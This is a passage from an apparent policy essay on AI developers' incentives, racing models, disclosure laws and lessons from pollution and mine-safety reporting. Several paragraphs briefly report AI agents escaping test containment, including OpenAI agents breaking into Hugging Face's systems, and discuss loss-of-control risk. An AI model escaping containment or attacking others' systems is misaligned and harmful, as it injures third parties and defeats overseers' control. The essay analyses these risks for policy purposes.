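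He explains the difference by asking how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, for the labs to accept it. Labs acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, just enough to make up for getting their money later. A lab racing on its own needs a reduction of about 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 again makes up for the later money, 0.005 comes from ignoring the danger to the other labs, and 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize.

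The 75 percent starting risk comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and these figures are not estimates of the real risk. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed, which builds in much of the contest's importance. The contest explains 65 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk, averaged over the two orders in which he could remove the forces. That share falls to 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75.

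Even Gan's common rule includes only what the labs stand to lose. In the earlier example, four perfectly coordinated developers would weigh their combined potential loss of $80 billion, or $120 billion with well-informed customers. They would then spend at most $1 billion, as the single developer did. Coordination protects developers from one another and benefits third parties only as a side effect.

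### What rivals do with the information

A developer's competitors read its disclosures too, along with customers and the public, and one well-known model suggests that this could be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

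Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en)

and if this comes to more than one, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A higher µ means more safety, because differences in ability then matter more than cutting corners.

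When every team can see everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. A leader that is far ahead can afford to be careful. A leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and therefore an 80 percent chance of disaster. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for three sets of values:

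| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but it isn't realistic for a company that tests its own models. The last two columns are more useful to compare, because disclosure would move developers from one to the other. At full enmity with two teams, learning about rivals' capabilities raises the danger from 33 to 42 percent. With five teams, this knowledge makes almost no difference. When enmity is lower and differences in ability matter less, it reduces the danger from 56 to 42 percent. So even in this model, knowing rivals' capabilities is not always harmful.

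The result also depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) add luck, so the leading team usually wins but not always. Teams that discover they are close then cut corners, while teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer. Customers can switch between AI models, so a lead of a few weeks probably doesn't settle the commercial contest, though it might if the first developer to automate its own research could then pull away from the rest.

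Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. Real developers can react, so information can also help them catch anyone who breaks an understanding to go slowly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold each other to a safe pace because each knows that the other will start racing if it cheats. If each firm can see the other's internal models only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development and the delay is 12 months. The cheating firm can then gain the equivalent of six months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint is possible only if the delay is short enough, so revealing internal progress sooner makes restraint easier to sustain. Earlier disclosure does not help when the risk is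 so low that the firms prefer to race anyway.

Some evidence suggests that developers think they have this kind of problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These statements don't bind either company, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do than a signed agreement would be.

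*Racing to Ruin* also gives a reason to be cautious about monitoring. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Both firms may race on until disaster if the delay is long, but they stop if it is short enough. A shorter delay also makes it more tempting for each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first. If each firm suspects that the other might never stop, a moderate improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, which a further improvement then restores.

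Safety commitments look more promising than capability reports, at least at first. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, because a developer has reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is close behind, but less reason if it also learns that the rival has committed to being careful.

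Gan is less optimistic about what one company can achieve. In his model, how rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by one lab depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with what a lab keeps whether it wins or loses. With three labs, the other two slow down only if the prize is more than three times that amount, and they speed up if it is less. In his main scenario the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a small amount of restraint has no effect on them. Greater restraint does slow them down, but only part of the way, so it reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds everyone.

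A commitment also has to be hard to break. SB 53 lets a large developer rewrite its own framework, and the penalty for violating the framework is small, so competitors have little reason to slow down in response. Illinois's yearly audits will give rivals better evidence of whether a developer has followed its framework, but they won't guarantee that the developer won't loosen it the next year.

The disclosures most likely to help are therefore binding safety commitments, independent evidence that a developer is keeping them, and safety techniques that competitors can copy. Rivals can't use any of these to judge how close they are to winning. Publishing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities has both benefits and risks. A finding that a model can break into well-defended networks can warn hospitals, but competitors also learn from it how far the developer has got. Publishing it when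 the model comes out probably does little harm, since competitors can then test the model for themselves.

Detailed reports on unreleased models are the hardest case. California keeps developers' summaries of the risks from internal use out of the public record. This makes sense if the danger is a race between closely matched rivals, but less sense if developers are trying to hold one another to a slower pace, because they then need to know quickly when one of them speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal internal progress before deployment. As a compromise, the evaluators could report only whether each developer had kept to an agreed limit, not how far it had progressed. This would require a limit, which none of the three American state laws sets.

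Publishing capability research could in theory help most. Gan shows that if every lab published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs release their findings late and keep some private, so they would still have a reason to race. Foreign competitors would also get the findings, as would companies not yet in the race. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about the number of firms, each new entrant would make the race more dangerous.

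## How much of catastrophic AI risk is missing knowledge

The developers in the earlier examples knew the odds of a catastrophe, and some went ahead anyway. Real developers don't know the odds, and everyone else knows even less, so perhaps ignorance is the main problem. A developer who knew that its model was likely to kill everyone would surely stop, because its executives, employees and shareholders would die too. If outsiders knew what developers know, they could push developers to be careful, and voters could decide sensibly whether to regulate the industry.

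### Would a developer who knew the risk stop?

Developers would probably stop if they knew the risk was high enough. Few people would accept a 50 percent chance of dying next year, along with their families, for any amount of money. At that level of risk, developers would want the same thing as everyone else, so telling them about the risk would be enough to make them stop, unless they expected their rivals to continue.

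Smaller risks are different. When US agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. The newsletter Platypus Economics explains the idea with 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. On this basis, a 1 percent risk of death costs one person $100,000. The same risk to all 340 million Americans costs $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

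For a developer with 5,000 employees, the risk to their lives comes to $500 million. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders also have an expected loss of $10 billion. Together these losses are about 0.03 percent of the loss to Americans, before counting the rest of the world. For Americans, a $20 billion precaution that removed the whole risk would be worth 1,700 times its cost, but a selfish developer would turn it down even if it knew all of this.

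The people who decide whether to release a model may also have much more to gain than anyone else. An executive who values their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the official figure, and expects to make $50 million from the release would accept a risk of death of up to about 5 percent. At the official figure, imposing a 5 percent risk of death on every American has a cost of $170 trillion. Developers' fear for their own lives is therefore a real safeguard, but only against risks large enough to outweigh their personal gain.

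### When a selfish choice is also the right one

The argument works better if the developer is a typical person, who gains as much from AI as anyone else and loses as much in a catastrophe. The Stanford economist Charles Jones shows why in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Because everyone gets the same growth and faces the same risk, the size of the population doesn't affect how long to run the AI. Someone who cared only about themselves would run it for exactly as long as a planner who cared about everyone.

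How long the AI is worth running depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about six for an average American today. The AI is worth running until the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. If γ is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life.

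In a second version of the model, the AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start and may also halve the death rate from other causes. The table shows the results of both versions (for the second, the top row uses a γ of 1.01).

| γ | Years of AI growth at a 1% annual risk | Total risk of extinction over those years | Largest one-time risk worth taking | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
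|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In one respect, these results support the view that information is the main problem. With log utility, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years if the annual risk is 1 percent. If the risk is 2 percent, the best choice in all three rows is not to run it at all. Nobody can measure the risk anywhere near precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent, and Jones calls his own figures for it "completely made up".

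But the table also shows that people who agree on every fact can still accept different levels of risk. A well-informed developer with log utility would knowingly take a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, while most people might refuse anything above 4 percent. Jones told Stanford GSB, his business school, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. The acceptable risk also depends heavily on what people hope AI will do for medicine. With a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a one-time risk of only about 7 percent, whereas halving the death rate as well as speeding up growth would justify 29 percent. A developer who is confident that AI will cure cancer could accept a very large risk without being ignorant or unusually selfish.

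### What safety is worth, and to whom

Population size does matter when the question is how much to pay for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. His model has a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which is

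δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, x is what each person spends, N is the number of people and α is how well the spending works. In the baseline case the risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The model gives no weight to future generations.

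The best policy in the baseline case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then drew the uncertain values at random 10 million times, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. The best level was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the draws and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

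I wouldn't treat any of these percentages as a budget, since nobody knows what the next $100 billion of safety research would achieve. But whatever the other values are, the Nx in the formula means that each person's spending reduces the risk to everyone. On Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the baseline case is worth about $3 to the whole population. Split among 340 million Americans, that is less than a hundred-millionth of a dollar for the person who spent it. A perfectly informed but selfish person would therefore pay nothing, although everyone would be better off if everyone paid.

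Jones concludes that there are "clearly huge externalities" to what the AI labs do, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

According to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, Jones is now on leave from Stanford at The Anthropic Institute, the research arm of the AI developer Anthropic, and co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on productivity and jobs. Platypus Economics points out that both papers came before he joined Anthropic.

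### Hidden facts, unknown facts and disagreement

Disclosure corrects information asymmetry because the developer already has the facts that outsiders lack. Under shared uncertainty, the developer lacks those facts too, so a disclosure law helps only if it leads someone to run new tests. People who have seen the same evidence may still disagree about what it means, and disclosure may not resolve that disagreement.

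AI pioneers' dispute over catastrophic risk seems to come mostly from differences in judgment, not missing information. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks such fears are overblown. Both men had worked inside large AI companies, so unpublished test results are unlikely to explain much of their disagreement. A commenter on Hyperdimensional, policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter, cites progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as a reason to doubt existential risk, but acknowledges that the problem remains unsolved. A more worried reader could accept both facts and put more weight on the second.

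Some recent accidents look more like shared uncertainty. The Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026) lists four organisations that announced, within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, serious failures to contain AI agents. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026), Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, says nobody had thought of that attack before. If he is right, OpenAI could not have warned anyone about it, though it could have tested its containment more thoroughly.

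*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026; preprint, not peer reviewed) studies what happens when nobody knows how harmful an AI system is and people disagree about it. In its model, one developer sells the system to identical households over two periods. Some of the harm falls on users, who pay less for the system if they expect to be harmed. The rest falls on everybody and grows with the number of users. The developer bears at most one household's share of this external harm.

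Suppose 999 households would each pay $100 for the system. Once each additional user costs every household and the developer 10 cents, the total harm per additional user is $100, and further sales are no longer worthwhile for society. The developer keeps selling until its own share of that harm rises from 10 cents to $100, a thousandfold increase. Telling households about the external harm would not change sales, because they suffer it whether they buy or not.

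The model also helps explain why nobody knows the size of the harm. The developer can try its system on a small group before releasing it to everyone, but it runs this trial only if it expects its own share of the harm to exceed what it earns from each sale. So if the expected harm is between 10 cents and $100 per person, society would want a limited trial, but the developer releases the system to everyone at once. A full release also shows how harmful the system is, but only after everyone has been exposed. A developer that bears none of the external harm never runs a trial to learn about that harm.

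I think this is the most useful idea in the paper, because it means that some of the missing knowledge results from the externality. Companies have little reason to pay to find out about harm they won't bear. They do sometimes hold back a release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks. In the paper's model, a developer would do that only if it expected to bear much of the harm itself. A real company might also do it out of conscience or concern for its reputation.

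Disagreement between the developer and the rest of society makes the problem worse. In the model, the developer is more optimistic, and the two sides can still disagree after seeing the results of a trial. Publishing the results is then not enough, because the developer may go ahead on evidence that would make a regulator stop. Taxes are also insufficient when the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. The paper recommends that the regulator limit the size of the trial and then use the results to decide whether to allow a general release.

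That recommendation relies on the regulator's judgement, because the model uses the regulator's beliefs to measure what is good for society. If the regulator is the one who is wrong about the risk, its decisions could make things worse. A trial is also much less useful if the developer can't withdraw the system afterwards, because the regulator then has to allow or forbid the release based on what it already believes. A developer couldn't withdraw a system if someone had copied its weights or if it had escaped control. The paper also mentions the danger that large companies will capture the regulator.

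### What citizens need to know

In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, based their case for transparency on the fact that people who buy nothing from a developer may still be able to vote on how the law treats it. The two still disagreed about SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. But they agreed that nobody knew whether the next decade of AI would matter about as much as the word processor or would produce machines more capable than people. They also agreed that the most advanced research was increasingly happening inside a few companies that rarely published it.

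Those companies had all said that AI policy should come out of democratic deliberation. Ball and Kokotajlo replied that the public can't deliberate about systems when it has no idea what they are. An ill-informed public might pass laws that do harm, or pass none when it needs them. In the worst case, a few companies and perhaps some senior officials would be the only people who knew about a system that could change the world. The two authors thought this would be incompatible with a republican form of government. They proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

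- Developers would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, as defined in their own safety plans. They would not have to say how they achieved it, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- Developers would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell a fault from intended behaviour.
- Developers would publish their safety cases, which are arguments for why a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive parts, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
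- The law would protect employees who report extreme risks or lawbreaking.

In Akerlof's market, the ignorant party is a buyer, who can use information to refuse a purchase or pay less, but here it is a citizen. A nurse at the imagined hospital who reads a developer's safety case can't refuse anything by herself, but she and other voters can demand a law that forbids a dangerous release or makes the developer bear the cost. The argument therefore applies to third parties, unlike the usual case for consumer disclosure. It also makes disclosure only a first step, because the developer's incentives stay the same until voters act on the information.

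Safety cases might also reduce shared uncertainty. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted scientists to read and criticise them, and an outsider may spot a danger that nobody at the company has thought of. Whether one does depends on how much the developer redacts.

SB 53 later adopted something like the third and fourth measures, but it does not require developers to tell the public about capabilities they discover in unreleased models. Announcing a capability without naming the company would partly address the worry that disclosure speeds up a race. But there are few companies at the frontier, so rivals could often guess which one it was, and all of them would learn that someone had achieved the capability.

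### Do regulators know enough?

Free-market analysts who oppose most AI regulation accept the basic theory of market failure. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* acknowledges that regulation will be necessary where current law is inadequate and market failures are substantial. In comments to regulators, the International Center for Law & Economics asks them to correct "demonstrated market failures" and to act only when the benefits exceed the costs. The question is therefore whether anyone has demonstrated a market failure in AI.

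The sceptics mostly doubt how likely and how large the harm is, and say less about who would bear it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would let people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against particular abuses, according to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute complains in its *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill the World's Next Tech Revolution* that much of the debate presumes the technology is dangerous. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, accepts that AI is risky but asks where exactly the risk attaches, since a law aimed at "AI" may miss that point. *Rules for Robots* warns against "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss seems to justify any sacrifice.

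Jones's spending model isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, though the warning about such reasoning is fair. He puts a finite value on lives, and if the baseline risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, optimal spending under his formula would be zero.

It is harder to say what would demonstrate a risk of extinction, because there are no earlier cases. The best available evidence is test results and near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face is a small example, in which the company suffered the attack even though it was not part of OpenAI's test. Londoño writes that loss of control "should be taken seriously", especially during testing. He blames the incidents at Anthropic and Meta on testers who gave the models internet access by mistake, and he wants developers to learn from all these cases and build better test environments. He opposes a pause because attackers could use it to catch up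 with defenders. His advice is sensible but incomplete, because better test environments cost money and outsiders get much of the benefit.

Even if the externality is real, regulators may not know how to correct it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* argues that neither federal nor state regulators have the knowledge to determine what AI should become. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks that regulating how people use AI within one country is broadly feasible, but that the usual tools work less well on the development of frontier models around the world. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* also argues that regulators can't be sure what will work, so they fall back on rules of thumb, which lead them to regulate too little in some cases and too much in others.

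Bronwyn Howell, interviewed in AEI's *Regulating AI*, says that guardrails rest on the assumption that we know which harms to look for. With a new medicine, she says, it is fairly obvious that the people harmed will be those who take it. She is making a point about knowledge, but her comparison also describes an externality. A drug company can find the people at risk and ask for their consent, but an AI developer can't do that with everyone an engineered pandemic might reach.

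Disclosure would remove some of this ignorance. Hadfield and Freedman think government struggles to turn a broad demand for safe AI into workable technical requirements partly because companies hold much of the necessary knowledge and often keep it proprietary. But better information would not remove the political worries. The R Street Institute compares AI safety fears to the Baptists' concerns in an old story about alcohol laws, in which Baptists wanted Sunday sales banned on moral grounds and bootleggers supported the ban for profit. A large developer that expects a rule to burden its smaller rivals may support it however much the public knows about AI.

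Thierer's main objection to precaution is that it prevents learning. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues that people improve technologies by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and that precautionary rules stop them. Reason quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought blocking new things could be dangerous because existing hazards would go on causing harm. Jones's results give this view some support, since the prospect of a lower death rate greatly increases the risk worth taking.

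Trial and error works well for software that corrupts records, because the company harmed can complain to the company that can fix it. It works badly for pandemics and not at all for extinction. Even when harms to third parties are smaller, the developer may learn little from them if the people it hurts cannot make it listen. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, says that heading off risks as they develop requires continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies. That seems unlikely to work if developers keep their most worrying findings to themselves, so people who share his view have good reason to support at least some disclosure.

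The International Center for Law & Economics also argues from the option value of information, which is the benefit of postponing a decision until you know more. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $100 billion if a danger is real and would waste $40 billion if it isn't, with even odds. Adopting it now has an expected value of $30 billion. If waiting a year would settle the question but allow $10 billion of harm if the danger is real, waiting is better, with an expected value of $45 billion. The case for waiting weakens as that harm grows, and above $40 billion it is better to adopt the rule now. Waiting also helps only if someone tests for the danger in the meantime, so the argument supports requiring developers to test their models and disclose the results.

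### Four cases

How far better information can help depends on who lacks it, who bears the harm and who is in a position to refuse.

| Case | Who lacks knowledge | Who bears the harm | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user bad advice | The user, and sometimes the developer | Mostly the user | The user |
| A system damages a customer's network | The customer, and sometimes the developer | Mostly the customer | The customer, before it depends on the system |
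| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital that never bought it | The hospital, and to some extent the developer | The hospital and its patients | The developer, but not the hospital |
| An engineered pandemic or loss of control | Everyone, to differing degrees | Everyone | Developers and governments, but no other individual or company |

Bad advice is mostly an information problem, but Guerreiro and colleagues also extend their model to users who ignore harm to themselves, such as the gradual loss of skills they no longer practise. These users pay full price for a harmful system, so the developer has no more reason to worry about that harm than about harm to strangers. Warning these users helps only if it changes their behaviour.

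The business with the damaged network is in a better position, since it can act on what it learns before it signs a contract.

The hospital isn't party to any deal it could refuse, but it can still use a warning. If a developer reports that its model can find a certain kind of weakness in hospital software, the hospital can fix that weakness before an attacker exploits it. Disclosure can therefore help a third party even if the developer becomes no more careful. But the hospital has to pay for the repair, and it may not have the staff to finish it in time.

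Developers probably know more than everyone else about the risk that AI could cause a pandemic or escape human control, but not nearly enough. Better tests could show them that a model is too dangerous to release, and they might well stop if the danger were extreme. If it were less extreme, the people at risk would need a government to refuse the risk on their behalf. A voter in California can ask for a stricter law, but someone in Nigeria who could die in the same pandemic has no vote there.

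## Evidence from pollution and mine-safety disclosure

A family living downstream of a chemical plant is in much the same position as the imagined hospital, because it has bought nothing from the plant and has no deal to refuse. American chemical plants have had to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s, and mines, oil and gas drillers and listed British companies have had their own disclosure duties since the early 2010s. Economists have therefore had time to check whether people outside the deal became safer.

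### Share prices and reported emissions

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires manufacturing plants that release more than a set amount of a listed toxic chemical to report their releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports as the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting requirement does not oblige plants to release less, but reported releases fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1999. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen 2001) credits the programme with a significant reduction beyond what the law required.

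The early studies looked at share prices. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, asked whether the Toxics Release Inventory figures that the EPA published in June 1989 were news to journalists and investors. He found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures, and that shares of companies in the inventory did worse than overall market movements would predict. Both groups were therefore paying attention, but a share price can fall because investors expect lawsuits or clean-up bills, even if the plant pollutes as much as before.

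Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the Toxics Release Inventory was published went on to cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. That fits the idea that investors can push a company to clean up. However, every company in the comparison had disclosed its emissions, so the study can't show what would have happened without the inventory. The companies whose share prices fell most may also have had the cheapest cuts still to make.

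*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) points out that most research on the inventory has a similar gap, because no comparable emissions data exist from before reporting began. Suppose a plant reported 100 tons in the first year and 60 tons nine years later. If it had already been cutting its releases by 5 percent a year, it would have reached 63 tons without the reporting requirement.

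Plants also report their own figures, often estimating their releases instead of measuring them. A plant can report less without making the air cleaner if it changes its estimation method, switches to a chemical that is not on the list or falls below the reporting threshold. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* tests whether disclosure caused the decline at oil refineries, using census data on each plant and differences between states. Bonetti and colleagues cite the paper as part of a heavy debate about the inventory and call the evidence for real effects mixed.

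A later study, Campa's *Press and Leaks* (2012), suggests that it matters who is nearby to read the figures. Campa combined the inventory's data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 with the locations and contents of newspapers. Plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions. In her model, companies respond to the threat of coverage because it could put customers off. That threat would be much weaker for a plant that sells solvents to other factories than for a company that sells shampoo to consumers, so disclosure would help the plant's neighbours less.

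### Fracking and the neighbours

Fracking provides the strongest evidence that disclosure can reduce harm to third parties. Drillers pump water, sand and chemicals into deep rock to release oil and gas, and very salty wastewater comes back up. A 2005 law exempted most fracking from the federal drinking-water rule on underground injection, so drillers did not have to say what they injected. Between 2010 and 2015, states with fracking began requiring drillers to publish each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals in the fluid, mostly through a website called FracFocus.

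Bonetti and colleagues studied rivers and streams in 16 of these states from 2006 to 2019, using records of 154,324 fracking wells and 325,351 water readings from 2,209 watersheds. A watershed is an area that drains into a single outflow, and these averaged about 230 square miles. The researchers measured four salts typical of fracking wastewater (bromide, chloride, barium and strontium).

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If salt fell by 15 percent in watersheds with fracking and by 4 percent in nearby ones without it, they would attribute the difference of 11 percentage points to the disclosure rule. Because the states adopted their rules at different times, a single event such as a recession is less likely to explain the result.

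Salt concentrations fell by between 9 and 14 percent after the rules took effect, although the change in bromide was not statistically significant. Several other findings make it more likely that the rules were responsible:

- Water pollutants unrelated to fracking did not fall in the same way, and neither did the four salts in watersheds that had only conventional drilling.
- Salt levels usually peak between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when a lot of wastewater reaches the surface. These peaks shrank by 22 percent.
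- In the four states with data on major spills, such incidents became 5 to 6 percent less likely in a given month.

This design avoids both main problems with the Toxics Release Inventory. The water readings began before the rules did, and they come mostly from government monitoring programmes, so a driller couldn't improve them by filling in a form differently.

More than 90 percent of the improvement came from cleaner wells, and the rest came from drilling fewer of them. Bonetti and colleagues cite estimates that preventing leaks adds about $800,000 to the cost of a well and that handling wastewater properly adds another $1.6 million, when the whole well costs between $4 million and $12 million. These precautions don't make the gas burn any better, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for it. In this case, companies seem to have taken precautions that their customers would not have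 paid for.

Bonetti and colleagues think operators polluted less because of public pressure. After the disclosure rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's effects on the environment, anti-fracking groups reported more volunteers, and there were more protests. Because these increases came after the rules, growing local anger is less likely to explain both the rules and the cleaner water. Water quality improved more where there was already a local newspaper or environmental group, and where coverage and volunteering increased most. It also improved more where listed companies owned a larger share of the wells, and where operators had to file sooner. Water quality improved further each time FracFocus became easier to use.

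These comparisons don't prove that protests made the water cleaner, because a county with a newspaper and an active environmental group probably differs from its neighbours in other ways. But it would be quite a coincidence if they all pointed in the same direction for unrelated reasons. Some of the pressure may also have come from the prospect that public debate would lead to stricter laws or even a ban.

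Surprisingly, the disclosure forms did not cover the main source of the pollution. They listed what operators pumped into a well, but most of the salt came from the wastewater that flowed out. Operators did report using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals, but the water improved no more where the chemicals had changed a lot than where they had hardly changed. It seems to have been enough that people knew who was drilling and where, and had something to complain about. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a safety framework doesn't measure harm either but does give critics something to hold a developer to.

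The study also has weaknesses. Lower salt concentrations don't show that anybody became healthier, because earlier research found that the salts from fracking were well below toxic levels. The estimated size of the effect has changed slightly, and *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023) put the upper end at 17 percent. Public pressure increased more in counties with wealthier and better-educated households, so disclosure may most help people who already have the time and money to complain, who are not necessarily the people at greatest risk.

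### Facts that were already public

In mining and carbon reporting, governments made companies repeat information that was already public. On April 5, 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal mine-safety agency had been posting inspection results, violations and injuries online since 2000, but its website ranked only 54,506th in the country by popularity when researchers checked in 2015. Congress responded to the disaster with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. It required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), most of them listed companies, to include deaths, serious citations and proposed penalties in their financial reports and to announce any "imminent danger order" within four business days.

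Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. The 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used data from 2002 to 2013. It reports that citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent at the mines covered by the rule, relative to the others, and injuries per hour worked fell by 13 percent. Coal output per hour worked also fell, by 7.1 percent, which added labour costs of about 0.9 percent of revenue.

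Minor citations, which companies did not have to include in their reports, fell along with serious ones. This suggests that inspectors were not downgrading serious violations to spare listed companies embarrassment, since that should have increased minor citations. An earlier study had found similar leniency among restaurant inspectors, who were more likely to give scores just above a grade boundary when customers would see the grades.

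The main weakness is that Congress acted right after a disaster, and public anger might have worried listed companies more than private ones. Christensen and colleagues tested this with a 2006 law that also followed a mining disaster but applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded to that law in much the same way, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. The injury figures also combine deaths with any injury that keeps a miner off work for at least a week, so we can infer very little about deaths alone from a 13 percent fall.

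Miners also differ from a third party like the hospital because they have a contract with the mine. A miner who learns that a mine is dangerous can ask for higher pay, call an inspector or look for another job, and the employer loses some working time when a miner is injured. So the study shows that disclosure can help people who are not customers, but these miners had more influence over the company than a stranger would.

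It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. Glaeser and Guay (2017), in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, discuss whether it can be used to determine more generally when putting information in SEC filings will spread it further. Olsen and colleagues (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, studied the same mine-safety rule and are more doubtful, arguing that such mandates are unlikely to achieve their goals unless governments first do the research to decide how serious an issue must be before a company has to report it.

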